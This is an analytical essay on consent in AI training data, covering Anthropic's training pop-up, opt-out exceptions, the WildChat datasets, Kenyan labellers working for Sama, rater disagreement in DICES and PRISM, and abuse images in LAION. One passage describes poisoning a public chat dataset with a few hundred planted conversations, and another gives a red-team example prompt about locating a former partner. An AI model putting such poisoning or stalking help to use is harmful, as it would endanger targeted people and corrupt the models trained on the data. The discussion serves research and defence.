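Existing Claude users saw a pop-up window with a large black "Accept" button and a small switch, already on, that allowed model training on their chats. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* calls this design manipulative because it encourages people to agree without noticing the switch. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* is more favourable, emphasising that Anthropic notified users and asked them to choose before collecting anything. After a deadline in October 2025,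 users had to make a selection to continue using Claude.

Both descriptions are accurate, but the criticism matters more for consent. Lawenda's figures on website owners suggest that most people keep the setting a company chooses for them. Many users who clicked "Accept" probably made no decision about training. Anthropic could have avoided this by showing two equally prominent buttons with neither selected.

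The Decoder also argues that the design breaks European privacy law, under which a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. That settles the matter only if Anthropic relies on consent. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the update invokes the company's "legitimate interest" in ensuring AI benefits society. That basis might make the design lawful without consent, but it wouldn't show that users had agreed.

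### What opting out and deleting leave in place

Users can opt out of Anthropic's training, with two exceptions. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation and may train on it. It may also use any conversation that its systems flag for safety review, according to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*.

Anthropic's documents describe the second exception differently. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* mentions training models for the Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on use. The privacy policy also lets Anthropic use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research", and it lists flagged material among the sources of training data for Anthropic's models generally. A user therefore can't tell whether a flagged chat could help train Claude itself or only the systems that monitor it.

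Anthropic separates flagged chats from the user's ID before training, but it may link them again to enforce its rules. According to *How long do you store my data?*, it keeps these chats for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. This exception to the opt-out can also affect people who have done nothing wrong, since a classifier could mistake a nurse's question about a dangerous dose for a threat. Training on such mistakes is especially useful for reducing false alarms, but the nurse may have opted out because she discusses patients.

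Deleting a chat affects only future training. Suppose a user leaves the training setting on and tells Claude about an illness in March, and Anthropic starts training a model on that chat in April. If she deletes the chat in May, it disappears from her history immediately and from Anthropic's storage systems within 30 days. Anthropic won't use it to train later models, but it won't remove it from the training run already in progress. Turning the setting off also affects only future training. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data, which may reduce what the model learns about her illness.

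### How OpenAI, Google and Meta compare

OpenAI explains its rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google explains its own in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which it updated in June 2026. Meta publishes an explanation of its training data. The table covers consumer accounts.

| Company | Default | Ways to refuse | Stated exceptions to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training on, with a choice at sign-up | Privacy setting or incognito chat | Flagged chats and feedback |
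| OpenAI | Training on | Privacy setting or temporary chat | Feedback |
| Google | Training on while "Keep Activity" is on | "Keep Activity" setting or temporary chat | Feedback and anonymised data |
| Meta | Training on | Objection form in the EU | None given |

After a user opts out, OpenAI promises only not to train on new conversations, whereas Anthropic also excludes earlier ones from future training. On that page, OpenAI mentions no exception that lets it train on flagged chats after an opt-out. It could still scan opted-out users' chats for misuse without training on them.

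When "Keep Activity" is off, Google still keeps chats for 72 hours and uses them to protect its services and the public, sometimes with human reviewers. When the setting is on, reviewers also read some chats to improve Google's models. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Google uses sound and video recordings from live conversations to improve its services only if the user agrees, and it could ask for the same permission for text.

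Meta gives users the least control. Its explanation of its training data doesn't mention an opt-out. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) offers people in the EU an objection form, but one passage describes the form as covering "public data", so it is unclear whether it also covers questions typed to the chatbot. Since December 2025, Meta's policy has also allowed it to use people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising, as Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

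OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) criticises this as a two-tier system of privacy. Paying for Claude Max or ChatGPT Pro doesn't put someone in the better tier, because subscribers have the same default as people who pay nothing.

### Consent in the research datasets

WildChat asked for permission much more directly. It offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for conversations, and visitors had to accept an agreement on data collection, use and sharing, then confirm it a second time, before they could open the chat. LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on its website's terms of use, which visitors had to accept and which allowed the team to release their conversations.

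Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details in ten languages from WildChat conversations, and replaced each internet address with a code. Even so, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the conversations often contain personal, private or identifiable information. WildChat's creators have since tried to remove personal details that other researchers reported, and they redact conversations when users ask.

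Even with names removed, several chats by one person may together identify them when no single chat would. Zhao and colleagues warned that researchers could link a user's chats through the coded addresses and browser details. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* did link them, even across different addresses, to study how people write stories with a chatbot. The paper did not try to identify the users, but anyone can download the dataset and try to do so.

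Open access also makes the data less reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations in a much larger version of WildChat that its creators released later. The paper used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity, which appeared to be non-conversational. An attacker could also use open access to submit poisoned conversations, and Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few hundred might be enough to plant a simple behaviour in a model.

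### Is the consent informed, specific and revocable?

WildChat comes closest to informed consent, since users knew their conversations would be published in exchange for free access. Even so, they may not have foreseen how much they would reveal over months of use. Users of commercial chatbots have a harder time finding out what they are agreeing to. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to compare six companies' practices, and they found that the main privacy policies left out important details that appeared in help pages and secondary policies. An Anthropic user who read only the switch in the pop-up could easily miss the exception for flagged chats.

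None of the arrangements is very specific about how conversations will be used. WildChat users agreed to research and publication, but the licence for the larger release requires only that people credit the source, so a company could train a commercial product on the data. The companies bundle many purposes into one setting. Someone who wants to help Anthropic detect scams must also help it build a better coding assistant. Separate switches for safety and general improvement would fix this, and would also show how many people want to contribute to safety when they have the choice.

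Anthropic's and OpenAI's users can at least withdraw from future training, but most Meta users have no clear way to. WildChat's creators can redact conversations from their own copy of the dataset, but not from copies that others have downloaded. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* avoids adding to this problem by releasing data that researchers must combine with the official WildChat dataset to recover the conversations. If WildChat's creators redact a conversation from the official dataset, new users of the later dataset won't receive it either.

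Under all of these arrangements, companies ask only the person typing, not the friends or relatives the conversation describes. Meta says it doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI. One member of a group chat can therefore make everyone else's messages available for training.

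## Who writes and labels harmful examples, and on what terms?

Developers also pay people to write, read and label harmful text. Taking such a job seems clearer consent than leaving a default setting on, but some workers say that they didn't know what the job would involve, or that it damaged their health.

### From a prompt to a training example

Making a safety dataset involves several jobs. Red-teamers attack a model by playing a malicious user and record what it gets wrong. Raters judge the model's answers. Labellers sort existing text into categories such as hate speech or threats, and reviewers check those labels and the mistakes of classifiers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who did content moderation (reviewing what users post online), data labelling or red-teaming, and 25 of them did more than one.

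Suppose a red-teamer pretends to be a man whose former partner has moved away, and asks a chatbot how to find her new address. The chatbot suggests several methods. The red-teamer saves the conversation and notes that the answer could help a stalker. A rater reads the conversation, answers a list of questions about possible harms and marks it unsafe. A reviewer then confirms the label.

The developer can now use the conversation to train a classifier. If the classifier gave it a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, training adjusts the parameters to raise that estimate, which also raises it for similar conversations. The developer can also have someone write a better answer and pair it with the bad one for preference training of the chatbot. Later, the classifier may wrongly flag a charity's advice on hiding from a stalker, and a reviewer will have to read that page to correct the mistake.

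### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time, describes the best-documented case. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages for labeling to Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. Many of the passages described child abuse, murder, torture or suicide in detail. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of toxic text for ChatGPT, and confirmed that the work also helped it remove such text from training data.

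About three dozen people labelled the examples, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of them and read internal documents, including payslips. Sama disputed several of the details.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions at any time |

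The workers had between two and four minutes for each passage, based on their own figures, and some passages were well over 1,000 words long. Most of the workers were junior labellers, who took home at most $1.44 an hour, according to Perrigo. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 at the time. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also covered its premises, benefits and supervisors.

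All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit text and let workers refuse any task without a penalty. But a right to refuse helps only if the contractor tells workers about it and doesn't cut their pay for using it.

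Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate project, and said OpenAI had then asked for images in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to other work, without the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for explicit content. The rest lost their jobs.

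### What the court cases have settled

The main lawsuits are about a related job, removing violent and hateful posts from Facebook, for which Sama also employed moderators in Nairobi. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. He alleges poor conditions and says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Another 185 moderators sued in 2023 over their pay, their dismissal and damage to their mental health, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. They want $1.6 billion in compensation. Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support (Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026)).

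Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no operations there and did not directly employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. It also overturned an order that would have kept the moderators on salary until the dispute ended.

No court has yet decided whether the companies mistreated the moderators. The labour court postponed rulings scheduled for February 2026, according to AllAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Despite its title, AllAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* describes only an order for a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The main case was still before the court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). One open question is whether recruits were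 told enough about the job before they accepted it. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators have filed a claim for 3.6 billion shillings.

A ruling for the Facebook moderators could affect AI developers, because they also rely on contractors to hire and look after the people who read harmful text. It wouldn't decide whether anyone treated OpenAI's labellers unfairly.

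Workers have also pressed their demands outside court. By October 2023, moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT were publicly calling on technology companies to address the harm the work does to workers (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). But they have little bargaining power when a contractor depends on a few large clients. After Sama stopped moderating content, it kept labelling AI data for Meta. When Meta ended that contract in April 2026, Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs.

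### Effects on mental health

Most of the research is on content moderators, whose work is similar to labelling. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24 percent had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34 percent had scores associated with clinical depression. In earlier surveys of anonymous volunteers, the figures were 35 and 48 percent. People harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer those surveys, so the later figures are probably more reliable for the company they cover.

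In one survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it even less often scored only slightly lower than the weekly and monthly group. This suggests daily exposure is the main problem, but the survey can't establish the cause. It asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing, and someone already unwell may find more content distressing.

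Some content moderators develop post-traumatic stress disorder. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one such patient at a hospital in Barcelona. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses lists repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible cause.

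Red-teamers may face a different risk, because they have to invent the abuse and play the abuser. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025), red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, even though they know they are talking to a machine. The paper compares this with an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real, and they still showed some when it communicated only by text.

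These reports don't show how common the harm is. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, and only nine of the 67 people in the *AURA* survey did any red-teaming. Nearly four in five of the survey's respondents were full-time employees, so it is also weak evidence about people on short contracts.

### Which protections have been tested?

Researchers have tested a few ways to protect workers, but employers and academics recommend many more. The table separates measures that studies have evaluated from those that are supported only by argument or comparison with other jobs.

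| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Blurring or filtering images | Tested: workers had fewer negative feelings and stayed efficient |
| Cheerful images during breaks | Tested: experienced moderators reported more stress |
| Resilience training | Followed over time, but without a comparison group |
| Counselling | Survey evidence only, with mixed results |
| Limits on exposure | Survey evidence only: daily exposure goes with more distress |
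| Right to refuse tasks, disclosure before hiring | Recommended or already in use, but with no measured effect on health |
| Debriefing and varied assignments for red-teamers | Recommended, based on practices in acting and social work |

The first two results come from earlier studies summarised in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025). Blurring is the best-supported measure, but it doesn't help people who have to read text, as OpenAI's labellers did.

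Savio and colleagues evaluated a resilience programme at TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employs them. They followed 311 moderators, who attended sessions during paid hours on skills such as calming the nervous system. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, did not increase significantly. Burnout got slightly worse, and resilience and satisfaction with the work fell a little.

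This is encouraging, but the study had no similar group that didn't take part, so nobody can tell whether the programme helped. Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey, and the researchers don't know how many of the others had left the company. People who found the work unbearable would be most likely to leave, which could make the remaining group look healthier.

At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. Employees may reasonably fear that a counsellor paid by their employer will repeat what they say. An independent counsellor might ease that fear, though the survey didn't test this.

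For red-teamers, Pendse and colleagues recommend methods that actors use to separate themselves from a role. These include discussing afterwards how the role felt, and using a different username or computer profile for the attacks. They also suggest varying assignments so that nobody works on one kind of abuse all the time. These measures are cheap to try, and an employer could introduce them in one team before another and compare the results.

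### Whose judgement becomes the label?

The choice of workers also affects the labels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Every rater judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any question. The team then excluded 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104.

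Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and the rest "unsure". Google's safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 percent of the conversations. On 30 percent, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and on 4 percent it was the other way round. A classifier trained on the experts' labels would therefore be much stricter than one trained on the majority's.

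Most datasets use only three to five raters per conversation, so chance matters too. Suppose a third of the population would call a conversation unsafe. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen raters do so is

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27,

or about 26 percent. The same conversation would get the label "unsafe" about one time in four and "safe" the rest of the time, depending on who happened to rate it.

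A larger panel reduces this problem, but taking the majority or average can still hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 25 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, including 20 of the 23 Black raters. The majority label is "safe", and a classifier trained on it learns to give such conversations a probability of harm close to zero. Training on the share of "unsafe" votes instead would raise the target to 24 percent. Neither target shows that the raters split by race. To use that information, the developer has to keep the votes by group and decide how much weight an objection from one group should carry.

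In the actual DICES data, Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure, and white raters did on two others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses these conversations together with a larger set rated by people in the United States and India, and finds that ethnicity, gender and age interact in their effect on safety ratings. A panel could therefore include enough women and enough Black people but still miss how young Black women see a conversation. However, some disagreement is just error, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate it from sincere differences of opinion.

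PRISM, a larger dataset, records which answers people prefer rather than which are safe. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places when only ratings by participants from Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only ratings by those from Africa were.

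Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the American sample, choices by 100 white people suited the population as a whole at least as well as choices by a representative 100, but left non-white people worse off. Participants scored refusals lower than other answers, so training a model on such scores without separate safety labels might teach it to refuse less often.

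Both projects asked for consent. An ethics board approved PRISM, and participants received £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Raters in DICES could skip questions or leave at any time without a penalty. Their consent form describes the payment as an "incentive" and not compensation. Neither the form nor the paper gives the amount, although Aroyo and colleagues state in the paper's checklist that the paper does. They also report that the form warned raters about possibly offensive conversations, but the version in their appendix has no such warning.

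### Can language models do the work instead?

Having language models write and grade safety examples can spare people a great deal of reading. One person labelling 150 to 250 passages per shift would need 200 to 333 shifts to label a dataset of 50,000 abusive passages. If a model labelled them and a person checked a random 1 percent, the checking would take two or three shifts.

Automation reduces human reading less if a checker has to read every passage on which two models disagree, or every one that a model rates as severe. Those passages may be the most disturbing in the dataset, so automation could mean that fewer people do the work but that their work is more distressing. Zhang and colleagues note concerns that automated red-teaming may miss harms and may not much reduce workers' exposure to harmful material.

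People also have to decide what the model should count as harmful. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, guided the model-written answers in its safety data. A model that applies such principles may be more consistent than 104 people, but it isn't necessarily right when they disagree. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to bring automatic judges closer to the opinions of a wider range of people.

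Flaws in a model that writes or grades training data can also pass into the model trained on that data, as happened with Olmo 2's automatic grader and in the experiments on subliminal learning. People therefore need to check the finished model as well as its training data. Letting models do most of the labelling still seems right for familiar kinds of abuse, with people handling new or disputed cases in short shifts and for better pay.

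### What would meaningful consent require?

Consent to this work has to be informed, so a worker needs more than a warning about "sensitive content". A consent form should describe the worst kinds of material, preferably with a mild example, and state how many hours a day the worker will spend on it. It should also explain the known risks to mental health, who provides counselling and what the employer can learn from the counselling sessions. Savio and colleagues report that TaskUs discusses the job with candidates and asks them to confirm that they are willing to do it, but didn't study whether this gives new employees realistic expectations.

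The form should also say what the labels are for, since someone may be willing to train a filter but not a commercial chatbot. It should explain who can see or reuse the worker's answers and personal details. The DICES form bars raters from sharing information about the study for five years. Pendse and colleagues warn that such confidentiality agreements make it risky for workers to speak about their distress, so a form should make clear that they can talk to a doctor, a lawyer, a union and one another.

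Finally, workers need to know what happens if they refuse a task or stop. By Perrigo's figures, junior labellers at Sama earned a basic $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 for explicit content. Those who moved to other work would therefore have lost nearly 30 percent of their regular pay, not counting performance bonuses, and few people supporting a family on $240 a month could easily afford that.

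People disagree about whether someone in this position can consent. Critics argue that agreement means little when the alternative is poverty, and that companies send the work to places where people can't afford to refuse it. Defenders reply that an offer of work gives people an option they didn't have before. One labeller told Perrigo that when Sama's managers said they were ending the project to protect employees, the workers answered that the project was how they provided for their families.

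Both arguments are reasonable, because ending the work to protect labellers can also hurt them. But a worker's need for money doesn't justify leaving out the risks or denying them counselling, and their signature doesn't make the employer's safety measures adequate. An employer could relieve some of the pressure by paying the same rate to people who switch to milder material, and could continue their counselling after they leave, since symptoms may outlast the job. A developer that was paying $12.50 an hour for work that earned the labellers less than $2 could not convincingly refuse these measures for lack of money.

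## When do consent and safety conflict?

Consent and safety conflict when a text would make a model safer but the person who wrote it, or whom it describes, would refuse its use. But they often support the same data choice. The clearest case is excluding images of child sexual abuse, because the children could not consent and a model trained on such images may learn to produce more.

### Abuse images in training sets

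LAION-5B, the public set of image links behind the German copyright case, included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it partly with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets a program check an image against a list of known abuse images without anyone looking at it. Cryptographic hashes match only identical files, while perceptual hashes also match resized or lightly edited copies. To find images not on any list, Thiel used classifiers and looked for images resembling known ones.

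The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to Fortune (2023), and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traces the material to many kinds of sites, including mainstream social media. By then, developers had used parts of the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

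LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later. It compared its records with about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million (LAION, 2024). LAION calls this number an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but the limit covers only images that those organisations already knew about. As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million links that had both suspicious keywords and a very high score from a classifier for explicit images.

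Datasets built for safety have also contained images of child abuse. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, pornography sites and elsewhere, to develop nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected images of abused or exploited minors in it, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. The collection had been available for download since 2019. Of 50 academic projects the centre reviewed, 13 used the images and 29 used a detector trained on them.

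Automatic screening also produces many false alarms. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web, removed 1,098,047 as possible abuse material before training its models, and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Human reviewers later found that 4,376 of them, or 0.4 percent, were genuine.

Removing a million harmless images does little damage to a training set, but Amazon's reports were also supposed to help investigators. The reports didn't include the images' sources, so NCMEC couldn't trace the images or get them taken down, according to an official in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed images. The same official says other companies sent far fewer reports, but more useful ones. NCMEC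 counts over 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data, not including Amazon's.

### When harmless data becomes harmful

A model could still produce illegal images even if every such image were removed from its training data. An image generator that has learned what astronauts and horses look like can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen such a picture. Similarly, a model can combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary photographs of children. Fortune reports that, before Thiel's study, researchers thought this was the only way such models produced abuse images.

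Safety guidance therefore covers lawful images too. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, wrote *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with several AI companies. Companies that adopted the accompanying principles commit to addressing the risk of having children and adult sexual content in the same image, video or audio training set. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to separate the two. A developer can do this by leaving sexual content out of a general image model's training data, or by leaving children out of the data for a model meant for adult content. LAION offers a stricter version of its dataset that omits most sexual images by removing about 3 percent of the original links. But as with weapons knowledge, fine-tuning an open-weight model can undo the separation.

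Consent for each image doesn't prevent a model from combining images in harmful ways. A parent may have agreed to publish a holiday photograph, and an adult performer may have agreed to publish a film, but neither agreed to let a model combine the two. A developer who checks licences one file at a time won't notice this danger, because it comes from having both kinds of image in the training data.

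Personal information in text is a simpler case. A language model trained on several pages containing the same phone number may memorise it and reproduce it when a prompt includes the words that preceded it. Removing such details protects the person and has almost no effect on the model's abilities. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models from a Swiss project, describes removing personally identifiable information from the models' training text. Such a filter has to be selective, because removing every passage that names a person would also remove most history and journalism.

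### Do refusals leave less reliable text?

A more general conflict could arise if careful publishers refuse AI training and careless ones don't. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones and 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

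Suppose a corpus contains 900 pages from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites. If a developer dropped 60 percent of the reputable pages and about 9 percent of the misinformation pages because their sites block AI crawlers, 360 reputable pages and about 91 misinformation pages would remain. The share of misinformation would double from 10 to about 20 percent. The effect would be smaller for most developers, because many sites block only some crawlers and some newspapers sell licences to AI companies whose crawlers they would otherwise block.

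The gap also depends on how one measures refusal. Some servers reject a crawler's requests regardless of their robots.txt file. When test requests used the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites appeared to block them. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a difference in what sites permit, but they did not examine any training set or test any model, so their results do not show that the difference affects model outputs. A developer can also offset the difference by filtering out unreliable sites, which requires no one's permission.

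### Training without the refused text

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on trained models in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value, and removed every site that blocked at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025. This cut the corpus by 8 percent. The shares of news and science fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the overall mix of topics hardly changed. For a third corpus, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they blocked crawlers, which cut about another 4 percent. They trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each corpus.

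| Training text | Average on ten general tests | Recognises how a *New York Times* article continues | Answers questions about *Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that refused | 42.8% | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% | 48.9% | 27.3% |

Leaving out the refused sites did not reduce the models' general knowledge. These models scored slightly lower on tests of whether they had memorised the newspaper's wording and learned its content, but each test had 1,000 questions, so differences of one or two points could be chance. Even without any of the listed news publishers, the model did no worse on questions about political claims and changing facts. Fan and colleagues think that other sites supplied the same facts, partly by republishing articles. If so, developers can leave out refused sites and still get those facts,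 but the publishers' refusals didn't keep their text out of the training data.

Honouring refusals did make the model worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims written to mislead it. The team suspects that news articles help a model resist such claims. The result on false claims comes closest to testing the worry about misinformation, but FineWeb-Edu probably contains few misinformation sites, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a less selective corpus.

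The other loss was in medicine. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that had refused permission. Adding those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on claims about health and science from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. In a shorter run, the biomedical research score did not improve and the health and science score rose by only 0.6 points.

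These experiments measured knowledge and memorisation, not safety as earlier sections defined it. The main tests included no harmful requests, jailbreaks or harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A chatbot with poorer medical knowledge can still harm someone who asks about a symptom, so medical publishers who withhold consent may affect users' safety even if the model refuses requests just as often. The experiments also used only one small model size.

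The original Apertus project complied strictly with site owners' refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, checked which sites blocked AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from every archived crawl since 2013, including pages that Common Crawl saved before the owner refused. English text lost more tokens than text in other languages. The finished model's scores don't isolate the effect of these removals on performance or safety, because Apertus also differs from other models in its languages, filters and post-training.

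For images, the result depends on how a developer treats sites whose wishes it doesn't know. *Apertus 1.5* considers two rules for MINT-1T, a large collection of text and images. Removing sites known to have refused would discard about 2 percent of it. Keeping only sites in the project's database of robots.txt files would discard about 96 percent, because nearly all the material comes from sites the database doesn't cover.

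A stricter approach is to use only text whose licence allows anyone to reuse it, or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained with similar computing budgets. Those Llama models date from 2023, and the comparison covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, not safety. An open licence also isn't quite consent to AI training, because many authors chose theirs before they could have anticipated chatbots.

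The evidence so far gives developers little reason to ignore refusals by ordinary websites. But it doesn't cover the texts that matter most for safety, which are a tiny part of the web and hardly affect an average score.

### Useful text that people would withhold

Abusive posts can help a model recognise abuse, as the experiments with 4chan text showed. The people who wrote the posts might refuse consent to their use in training because they are embarrassed or afraid of being identified. It seems wrong to let someone who threatens a stranger decide whether a detector can be trained on the threat. But if the post contains the target's name or address, the target has a much better reason to object.

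Accounts by victims raise the opposite problem. A woman's post on a support forum about how her partner gradually took control of her money and phone could help a model detect the same pattern in another user's questions. But she wrote for people in her situation, perhaps under a false name, and may not want a company to copy her story. If forum members learn that developers collect their posts to make models safer, some may stop writing, which could make the forum less useful to the people it protects.

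Some science is dual-use, meaning it can serve both medicine and weapons. If a virology journal blocks AI crawlers, for example, a model may know less that would help someone make a pathogen, but it may also be worse at helping a doctor. The publisher is probably refusing for commercial reasons, so its refusal doesn't show which papers are dangerous, and a developer still has to judge that separately.

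Developers have four main alternatives to taking such text unchanged.

| Option | Effect on consent | Risk for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Can hide the people described, but still uses the author's work | Loses detail, or preserves a dangerous fact |
| Gated access | Limits who sees the text, but doesn't supply permission | Shuts out some useful research |
| Licensing | Pays or asks the rights holder, but not the people described | Leaves out those who refuse |
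| Model-written substitutes | Avoids copying a particular person's text | May miss what real cases look like |

Rewriting works well for abusive posts because a developer can change names and places and add an explanation while keeping the pattern of the abuse. It works less well for a victim's account, because a distinctive sequence of events may identify someone even after every name has changed, and the author has still not agreed to its use.

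For accounts of abuse, licensing seems best if it means asking each author and not just the company that owns the forum where they posted. A support organisation could collect stories from volunteers, let them restrict the stories' use to detecting abuse, and pay them. The volunteers may differ from people who are still in danger, so a detector trained on the volunteers' stories would need testing on other cases.

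Gated access is most useful for dual-use science, for which O'Brien and colleagues propose a separate database open to vetted laboratories. LAION also gates its cleaned dataset by asking researchers to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. But gating doesn't remove copies made earlier, and a researcher's agreement to the terms doesn't mean that the people in the pictures have consented.

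Model-written examples are cheap to produce and protect people's privacy, so a developer should usually try them first. Nobody has shown how much less protection they provide than real messages, because the studies of chatbot conversations didn't compare the two. They also don't entirely remove the question of consent, since language models learn to write convincing threats by training on real ones.

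### Should safety override a refusal?

A safety exception would let developers use some data against the wishes of the people it came from if the purpose is to prevent harm. Supporters can point to similar exceptions, such as one that Lee and colleagues note in Germany, where robots.txt is legally enforceable but scientific research is exempt.

Child protection is a closer precedent. NCMEC's analysts review abuse images without being able to ask most of the people in them for consent, and turn confirmed images into hashes. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Few people would want to abolish this system for lack of consent, because it protects the people whose images it uses.

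Supporters also argue that a refusal can put others at risk. If everyone who sends threats could withdraw them from training data, detectors would be trained only on threats from people willing to share them, who are probably not typical senders. The users a better detector would protect also have interests, but nobody asks them to consent to leaving the examples out.

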